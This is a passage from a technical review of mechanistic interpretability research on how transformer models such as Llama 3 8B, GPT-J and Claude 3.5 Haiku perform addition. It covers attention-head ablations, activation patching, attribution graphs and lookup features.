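Layers 15 and 16 have 64 heads between them. The researchers removed these one by one, each time choosing the head whose removal did the least damage. For A + B + C, accuracy was still 95.5% after they had removed 59 heads. As they removed the last five one at a time, it fell to 93.0%, 64.5%, 8.5%, 1.5% and finally 0.5%. For A + B − C, accuracy was 95.0% after 56 removals. When they repeated the procedure without any other restrictions on the model, they could remove 59 and 58 heads, respectively, and accuracy stayed above 98%.

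Three of the heads that matter most for A + B + C each attend to a different operand:

| Operand | Layer | Head |
|---|---|---|
| First | 16 | 21 |
| Second | 15 | 13 |
| Third | 15 | 3 |

The first two are the same heads that Nikankin and colleagues found for two operands. One group swapped activations between prompts and the other cut connections, so their agreement strongly supports both studies. A single head may carry only part of what the model needs, though. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) splits the attention of Llama 3.1 8B into many smaller units and describes a family of these units that is active on prompts such as "36 + 62 =". Each one fetches only certain operands, by its own rules of thumb.

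To check whether the reduced model works like the full one, the researchers blocked attention from the last token to all the others in the full Llama 3 8B, one layer at a time. Blocking it in layer 15 caused a large drop on every task, and blocking it in layer 16 did so on all but two. The logit lens also gave similar results for the full and reduced models, with the right answer clearly among the top three tokens from around layer 24.

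Mamidanna and colleagues leave open why blocking layer 13 hurt performance on A − B − C and A − B + C, when the reduced model, whose tokens exchange no numbers in that layer, solved A − B − C almost perfectly. Blocking removes everything the last token would have received, while CAMA keeps whatever is common to all problems of the same type. Layer 13 may therefore pass the last token general information, such as the fact that the first operation is a subtraction.

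Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, found nearly the same boundary with other methods. The prompts were three-digit additions such as "Calculate: 347+231 = ", which Llama 3 8B had to answer with a single token. Yan overwrote vectors in one prompt with those from another and checked whether the model gave the other prompt's answer. Converted to layers counted from 0, overwriting the last token's vector never worked up to layer 15 and always worked from layer 16. Overwriting all the other vectors produced the opposite pattern. Switching off attention entirely in layers 17 to 31 left at least 99.9% of the answers right, but also switching it off in layer 16 reduced accuracy to about zero. This last boundary is taken from the paper's table, and the paper's text puts it one layer earlier.

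The two studies agree on when the transfer ends, but less well on when it starts. If the second operand reaches the last token at layer 15, overwriting the earlier tokens after that layer is too late to change it, so the model should add one operand from the other prompt to one from the original. Yan instead reports that the model gives the other prompt's exact answer in about 99% of cases. Either layer 16 can move both operands to the last token in these prompts, or the 99% summarizes all layers up to 15 and the value for layer 15 alone is lower.

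### What tokens need from each other early on

Mamidanna and colleagues also tried four simpler replacements for the waiting layers. None of them produced a single right answer.

| Replacement | What layer 15 receives at "5" in "10+5=" |
|---|---|
| Direct copy | the embedding of "5", without any processing |
| Random tokens | the average vector at "5" after random tokens from the whole vocabulary |
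| Attention to self only | the vector at "5" when every token may attend only to itself and the start token |
| Isolated run | the vector at "5" when the model reads only the start token and "5" |

The direct copy fails because layer 15 was trained on vectors that 15 layers have processed, and a bare embedding is very different from them. Random tokens give the 5 a context, but one that rarely involves addition, because hardly any of the texts in the average contain a sum.

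The other two experiments are more interesting because they let each token go through all 15 layers, so the model can still work out the size and digits of a 5. In both, the 5 can use information only from itself and the start token, and the main difference is how far away the start token is. They are therefore almost the same experiment, and their failures should count as one piece of evidence.

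In CAMA and the other two methods, the vector at "10" is the same as in the full model, and the vector at "5" contains no information about the 10. Only CAMA keeps the information that the vector at "5" would contain in any addition. The model keeps nearly all its right answers with CAMA and none with the other two methods. So early attention between tokens is necessary, but it only has to convey the type of problem, not the other numbers.

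This general information might include the operator, which the last token needs. If Llama 3 8B normally moves it there in layer 2, blocking attention until layer 15 would prevent that. The operands may also need context. For instance, the heads in layers 15 and 16 have to find the second number, which may be easier if the vector at "5" already marks it as a second operand.

Another result supports the second possibility. When the researchers ended the waiting period at or before layer 6 and let the last token attend to everything from then on, performance got worse, even though the last token had more access than before. The drop must have come from the other tokens, which could no longer attend to each other. They evidently need general context from their neighbours in roughly the first seven layers, but not afterwards.

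Mamidanna and colleagues give a similar explanation, that isolated tokens lack the background needed to represent the structure of the problem. But the score of zero could also arise because the later layers receive a combination of vectors that never occurs in normal text. A more specific test would keep the averages but compute the one at "=" from subtractions. If the model then answered "5" to "10+5=", the general information would clearly include the operator.

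### Other wordings and other models

The researchers tested the same reduced version of Llama 3 8B on five other ways of asking for a sum or a difference. The full model solved at least 99% of each kind.

| Prompt for the addition | Faithfulness, addition | Faithfulness, subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of 10 and 5 is | 100% | 100% |
| What is the sum of 10 and 5? Answer: | 100% | 100% |
| If you add 10 to 5, you will get | 99.5% | 90.5% |
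| John has 10 cookies. Jane has 5 cookies. Together they have | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| A short Python program that sets a to 10 and b to 5 and prints a + b | 0.1% | 2.0% |

The first three rows come close to "ten plus five is", but they use numerals, and no prompt in the experiment uses number words. The claim that "ten" and "five" can go just as long without exchanging information therefore rests on the evidence that GPT-J and the Llama models process words and numerals in similar ways. It wouldn't extend to "twenty-five" in any case, because combining several tokens into one number requires exchanging the information that CAMA removes. For this reason, Mamidanna and colleagues exclude models such as Gemma and Qwen, which split every number into digits.

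The paper attributes the failure on the cookie and Python problems to missing components for understanding language and code. That may be only part of the explanation. If the averages were taken over prompts with the same wording and different numbers, as in the other tasks, the vectors should keep most of the model's information about John and Jane. The averages remove the numbers, so these may have to take a different route. In the Python program, the "a" in the print command might first have to get its value from the line that sets it to 10. That would require an exchange between two earlier tokens, which the reduced model doesn't allow in any layer. A shorter waiting period might also have been enough to restore performance on the word problems, but the paper reports only the version with 15 layers.

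In GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B, the picture is blurrier. Neither model is good at sums of three numbers, so the researchers used two. There is no sharp boundary, and performance is decent only if the waiting period lasts no longer than about 11 layers. They settled on the following versions:

| Model | Total layers | Waiting | Transfer | A + B | A − B | A × B | A ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
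| GPT-J | 28 | 0 to 8 | 9 to 16 | 64.7% | 50.6% | 79.4% | 44.0% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 0 to 8 | 9 to 15 | 62.0% | 55.1% | 78.0% | 49.0% |

A faithfulness of 65% is hard to interpret when the full GPT-J solves only 55.9% of the additions in this format. The transfer starts at layer 9, which agrees with Kantamneni and Tegmark, who place most of GPT-J's operand heads in layers 9 to 14. They also found heads in layers 15 to 18 that attend to both operands and the last token. Ending the transfer at layer 16 cuts off some of these heads, which may explain part of the loss of faithfulness. Still, the very short transfer in Llama 3 8B doesn't seem to be a general property of transformers.

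### Partial results before the last token

Llama 3 8B does not need to compute a partial sum at the second number to add three numbers. In "42 + 20 + 15 = ", it could compute 62 at the token "20" for later use at the last token. The reduced model cannot do this, because the vector at "20" has no information about the 42 up to layer 14 and cannot attend to it after that. The reduced model still gets 99.5% of the answers right.

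An ablation can only show that the model doesn't need what was removed, so this result doesn't establish Mamidanna and colleagues' further inference that the model doesn't combine numbers at earlier tokens at all. The full model might work out 62 at "20" in every run and then ignore it, or use it alongside a second calculation at the last token.

Other studies of plain arithmetic mostly support these findings. In *Memory or Reasoning?*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined expressions with several operations and also found that attention gathers the information at the last token without working through the expression token by token. For some expressions, the final result depended on an intermediate one, but the model produced both at the last token.

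Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, tested the full model directly, using Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28 layers. In these problems, one equation gives b and another uses it, and the model has to answer at once. Take two problems with the same answer:

- a = 1 + b, b = 3 + 2, so b is 5 and a is 6.
- a = 2 + b, b = 2 + 2, so b is 4 and a is 6.

Five tokens lie between the equation for b and the position where the model answers. Merin replaced the vectors at all five, in every layer, with those from the other problem. If these tokens carried b, the model would compute 1 + 4 for the first problem and answer 5, which is wrong for both original problems. The answer changed this way in 0.2% to 0.3% of 1,000 pairs of each type. Replacing the vectors at the operand that differed, here the 3, produced the predicted answer in 88% to 90% of pairs.

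Merin found some signs of earlier computation. When two problems differed only in the first operand of b's equation and Merin replaced the vector at the second operand, the answer changed as predicted in 6% to 7% of pairs. The second operand's token therefore carries a little information about the first operand, or about b. In another version, where the problems had different answers, replacing the five tokens gave the other problem's answer in 8% of pairs, mostly because of the equals sign just before the answer. Merin considers this result unclear.

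Models can hold an intermediate result at an earlier token. Merin gave the same model sentences such as "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", which require it to find the country first. Merin then replaced only the part of the vector at the city's name that represents the country, using the matching part for another country. The answer changed to that country's capital in 79% of pairs. Small networks trained only on arithmetic also compute intermediate results at earlier tokens. In those described by *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024), the parts that act before the equals sign often compute information for several digits of the answer.

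### Differences between numbers in a sequence

The best evidence against a general rule comes from a close relative of Llama 3 8B. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* gave the model sequences of 29 numbers with commas between them and had it predict the next. Each sequence starts as a random walk, and the same steps then recur from a different starting number. One example includes this passage early on:

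411, 417, 409

The sequence ends with "444, 450,", a step of +6. The step from 411 to 417 was also +6, and the one after it was −8, so the next number should be 442. No number repeats within a sequence, so the model can't find the answer by copying an earlier one.

The model's average error of 4.27 and R² of 0.9958 are much less impressive than they look, though the study describes its performance as strong. The steps range from −9 to 9, excluding 0, so a model that just repeated the last number would have an average error of about 5. If the numbers were spread evenly between 0 and 999, it would also have an R² above 0.999. But the experiments on the model's internals used 100 of the sequences it got exactly right.

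Linear probes can read the step of −8 from the vector at "409" after layer 7. Even if the probes do the subtraction themselves, information about 417 must have reached "409" by then. Probes for the same step at the last number of the sequence failed completely, so the information isn't spread over the whole text.

The study then tested whether the model uses this vector, roughly as follows:

1. Run the original sequence and save the vectors.
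2. Run a sequence that consists only of the number 100, where every step is 0.
3. In this second run, replace the vectors at one token with the saved ones, from a given layer up to the last.
4. Also replace the last token's query vectors, which determine where its heads look but not what they copy.
5. Measure how much the probability of 92, or 100 − 8, increases.

The probability of 92 rose sharply when the replaced token was the one that had held "409" and the replacement began at layer 14 or later. The number 92 appears in neither sequence, so the model must have taken the step of −8 from that one token's vector and applied it to the 100 at the end. It could conceivably have found both 417 and 409 in the vector and subtracted them at the last token, but even then an earlier token would have combined information about two numbers, and the model would have used it.

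The method has a weakness. Replacements that began before layer 14 also covered the later layers, so they should have worked as well, but they didn't. The study suggests this happened because the two runs' representations became mixed, but doesn't test that explanation.

Further experiments examined how the model finds the right step. The heads that affected the prediction attended most to five tokens, including the last number, the number before it, "417" and "409". The researchers also swapped the keys of "417" and "409", the vectors used to determine where heads attend. This made the model more likely to apply +6, but −8 was still more likely. The model seems to find the right step partly by position.

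Llama 3.1 8B therefore combines numbers at earlier tokens in some texts, and Mamidanna and colleagues are right only about plain sums. Their suggested reason for the pattern in sums might also explain why sequences differ. A model is trained to predict the next token at every position, so training does little to encourage it to compute results that it will need only later. In a sequence, however, the step from 417 to 409 is useful straight away, because it helps to predict the number after the next comma. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it fits "10+5=", where computing 15 at the 5 does not help the model predict the equals sign that follows.

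## Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59

The experiments so far used models whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic's researchers studied addition in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the method and follow a single sum, "calc: 36+59=", through the model. Haiku correctly solves all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in this format. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) look for the same components in other kinds of text.

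The results show the order of the steps, but they can't be compared layer by layer with those for GPT-J or Llama 3 8B because Anthropic has not published how many layers Haiku has.

### How to make an attribution graph

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes its role in a calculation hard to describe. Ameisen and colleagues replace the neurons with features, units that are active less often and are easier to label. An attribution graph shows how the features active on one prompt influence each other and the answer. The researchers make one in four steps:

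1. They train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs. Unlike the sparse autoencoder that Gould and colleagues used on Pythia, a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so its features describe what the MLP computes and not only what a vector contains.
2. They run one prompt through the model and keep the attention weights from that run. At each point where the transcoder's imitation is wrong, they add a correction, called an error node. With these corrections, the replacement gives exactly the same output as Haiku on this prompt.
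3. They compute how much each active feature contributes to every later one.
4. They remove the features and connections that matter least, and group similar features by hand.

The transcoder works as follows, with layers counted from 1:

a(l) = JumpReLU(W_enc(l) · x(l))

ŷ(l) = W_dec(1→l) · a(1) + … + W_dec(l→l) · a(l)

- x(l) is the residual stream at layer l.
- a(l) lists the activations of that layer's features. JumpReLU sets every activation below a threshold to zero.
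- ŷ(l) is the imitation of the MLP's output in layer l. It can draw on features from all layers up to l.
- W_enc and W_dec are matrices that the transcoder learns.

Training penalizes imitation errors and active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, about 235 of which are active at a typical token.

The contribution of a feature s to a later feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

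where a_s is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection between them, including any route through attention heads. Because the attention weights are fixed, these contributions simply add up, and t becomes active if the total exceeds its threshold. Removing the least important parts typically leaves about a tenth of the features, which still account for about 80% of the behaviour that the full graph explains.

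### What the operand plots show

Researchers usually label a feature by looking at texts in which it is active. Addition allows a more exact method. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 sums and recorded each feature's activation at the equals sign. They then plotted the activations on a square, with the first operand on one axis and the second on the other. The shape shows what the feature responds to:

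| Pattern in the plot | What the feature responds to |
|---|---|
| A stripe parallel to one axis | one operand, such as a second number near 59 |
| A single patch | two approximate sizes, such as a number near 36 plus one near 60 |
| A regular grid of dots | two last digits, such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 |
| One diagonal band | an approximate sum, such as 92 |
| Parallel diagonals ten apart | the last digit of the sum |

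These plots describe a feature completely for sums in this range. The researchers also used them to find mistakes in their labels. Looking only at ordinary text, they had labeled a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" as a feature for sums ending in 5, because a number ending in 5 often came next. Most subjects don't allow such a check, so labels for features outside arithmetic are probably less reliable.

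### Three kinds of information about each operand

The graph contains features at each operand's token for the exact number, its last digit and its approximate size. For 36, one group of features represents a number ending in 6 and another represents a number around 30. The model thus represents both the last digit and the approximate size of each operand before attention moves any information to the equals sign.

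One of Haiku's features for numbers ending in 6 is also active on the words "six" and "June". Gould and colleagues found the same kind of feature in Pythia. The Haiku feature's activity on "six" suggests that the model could handle number words in the same way as numerals. But the researchers traced sums only in numerals, so this is their closest evidence on sums such as "ten plus five".

At the equals sign, the information about the two operands comes together. The graph has a path for the last digit and others for the approximate size:

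| Step | Last digit | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Operands | ends in 6, ends in 9 | near 30, near 59 |
| Combination | ends in 6 plus ends in 9 | near 36 plus near 60 |
| Sum | ends in 5 | near 92 |

Features for sums ending in 95 then combine these results and make "95" the most likely output. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, since 85 is seven away. The model doesn't need to carry a 1 from the ones column, because the approximate sum determines the tens digit.

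This only works if the approximation is good enough. Rounding both operands to the nearest ten would give 40 + 60 = 100, which is equally far from 95 and 105. Ameisen and colleagues distinguish a rough path from one with moderate precision, and the more precise path would help avoid such ties.

The features broadly match the simple rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama's late neurons and the split between size and remainders that Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL. They also overlap with the helix, although a feature for numbers that begin with 95 doesn't fit the helix's repeating waves. The graph adds the connections between the rules.

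### Why the model needs lookup features

Ameisen and colleagues call the features in the middle row of the table lookup features, because they work like entries in an addition table. Suppose "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" each contribute 1.0 to such a feature, and its threshold is 1.5. The feature is then active for 36 + 59 but not for 36 + 52, where only "ends in 6" contributes.

The model could not go directly from the operands to a feature for sums ending in 5. If each operand makes its own contribution to the feature's input f, then

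f(36, 59) + f(32, 53) = f(36, 53) + f(32, 59)

Both sums on the left end in 5 (95 and 85), so the feature should be active for both. But if both terms on the left are above the threshold, at least one term on the right must be too, and neither of those sums (89 and 91) ends in 5. Lookup features solve this problem by adding an intermediate step. Ten combinations of last digits give a 5, including 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, and the sum feature can become active whenever one of the matching lookup features does.

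The argument applies to units that take a weighted sum of their inputs and compare it with a threshold. Transcoder features all have this form, so a transcoder would need lookup features even if the original model had a more direct method. The gated neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, multiply two weighted sums and don't have this limitation. Lookup features in a graph are therefore not enough to show that the model itself works this way, so the researchers also had to change those features and observe Haiku's answer.

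### Reversing the features

The researchers did this by setting each group of features to the negative of its normal activation, and they kept the attention weights fixed. The main results for 36 + 59 were:

| Features reversed | Result |
|---|---|
| Ends in 6 | Haiku answers 98 |
| Ends in 9 | Haiku answers 91 |
| Near 30, or near 59 | the approximate path weakens, while the last-digit path stays intact |
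| Ends in 6 plus ends in 9 | the probability spreads over a range of about five numbers |
| Sum ends in 95 | the probability spreads over a wider range |

Both wrong answers have the correct tens digit, 9. Reversing the "ends in 6" features also suppressed the later features for the last digit but left the features for a sum near 92 mostly unchanged. This is good evidence that Haiku handles the last digit and the approximate size separately, and that the separation begins at the tokens for 36 and 59.

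The exact wrong answers are harder to explain. An answer of 98 would make sense if Haiku had added 9 to itself to get the last digit, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same reasoning, reversing "ends in 9" should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answers 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from these digits.

Some of the agreement between the graph and the experiments is also to be expected, because with fixed attention weights, reversing a feature almost has to produce the predicted effect on the features directly connected to it. The stronger test is whether features further along, and the answer itself, change as predicted. The researchers typically tried several ranges of layers for each change and used the one with the largest effect, so the results are better evidence that the paths can influence the answer than of how much each path contributes.

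Haiku's normal activations may also never reach the reversed values. Ameisen and colleagues often needed such strong changes to affect the output, and they suspect their features capture only part of each mechanism.

### The same features in citations and tables

Lindsey and colleagues noticed that the lookup feature for 6 and 9 is active in many texts that contain no plus sign. In a table of astronomical measurements, for example, one period begins at minute 6 and the previous ones lasted 38 to 39 minutes. The feature is active where the model has to predict the minute the period ends, 45. In a table of business costs, it is active where the amount rises from $26,880 to $35,820, probably because 26 plus about 9 gives 35, the first two digits of the new amount.

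In the best example, the model has to predict the year, 1995, in a citation of an article from volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. If the first volume appeared in 1960, then volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. The text doesn't mention 1959 or 1960, so the model has to use information about the journal from its training.

The attribution graph for this citation shares five features with the graphs for plain sums. It also has features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in a year ending in 0. The model thus seems to represent even a number it has to recall by its approximate size and last digit.

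Lindsey and colleagues tested the lookup feature by replacing it with the one for two numbers ending in 9. The prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, because 9 + 9 ends in 8. This result is clearer than the 98 they got for 36 + 59 by reversing a feature, which only removes or opposes the old digit. With replacement, they chose the new digits and could predict the outcome.

The result fits Naganna and colleagues' finding that Llama 3 8B uses some of the same late neurons for symbols, code and word problems. It doesn't explain how Haiku recognizes that a citation requires addition or how it selects the two numbers, which Lindsey and colleagues leave to future research.

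The features can also supply an intermediate result. For "assert (4 + 5) \* 3 ==", Haiku correctly predicts 27. The features for 4 + 5 promote 9 as an output, but they also activate features that use the 9 in the multiplication. Other features respond to the type of expression and help the model give 27 instead of 9.

### Haiku's own account of the method

After Haiku answered 95 in a chat, the researchers asked how it got the result. It described the usual school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The graph for this chat contained the same operand, lookup and sum features as the graph for the shorter prompt.

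The explanation is partly right, because the model does combine the 6 with the 9. But the graph shows no carry and no separate addition of the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through a different process. The graph covers only part of the computation, so a carry could exist outside it. Even so, the explanation omits the approximate path, which plays a large role in the answer.

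### What the graphs leave out

The most important gap for this subject is that an attribution graph shows what information attention heads move from "36" to the equals sign, but not why those heads attend to "36". In the graph for one multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Haiku's answer traced back to a feature on the correct option, but the graph didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. Similarly, the graph for 36 + 59 doesn't show which heads fetch each operand in Haiku, although Nikankin and colleagues identified such heads in Llama 3 8B.

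The transcoder is also imperfect, with a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7% for Haiku. The error nodes make up for this on the prompt under study, but nobody can interpret them, and the graph doesn't show what causes them.

The replacement can also match the model's activations but compute them differently. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on a smaller, 18-layer research model by making the same changes in the replacement and in the original. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they diverged over the following layers. Short connections in a graph are therefore more trustworthy than long chains.

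Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present mostly successful cases, and even these cover only a small fraction of what the model does.

The detailed graph and the interventions also cover only one plain sum. But Ameisen and colleagues also examined the connections among all features that were active in at least 10 of the 10,000 sums, and most of these connections made sense. The 18-layer model, which solved 98.6% of the sums, had similar but less precise features. The structure is therefore probably not peculiar to 36 + 59, although the connections don't show how much the model relies on each path in a particular sum.

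### Tests on other models

Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on Haiku without its weights, but they can apply the method to open models. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* computes attribution graphs for models that already have trained transcoders and lets users change the features.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests the method on GPT-2 Small. The task is to compare numbers. After "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should predict a number above 11. Earlier research had found neurons in the model that promote later years and suppress earlier ones, so Goodfire could compare the transcoder's features with a known mechanism.

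Many features made sense, including some for large numbers and some for odd or even ones, but the match with the neurons was incomplete. The feature with the strongest influence on the output "18" promotes large numbers whatever the first year is, so it would favour 62 even after 1790. Another feature contributes only when the first year is between 1706 and 1714.

Goodfire selected the features using a single prompt, the one with 1711, which may explain why some of them work only for years near 1711. The features for 36 + 59 also come from one prompt, but their operand plots cover all 10,000 sums, so a feature that worked only near 36 and 59 would be easy to spot.
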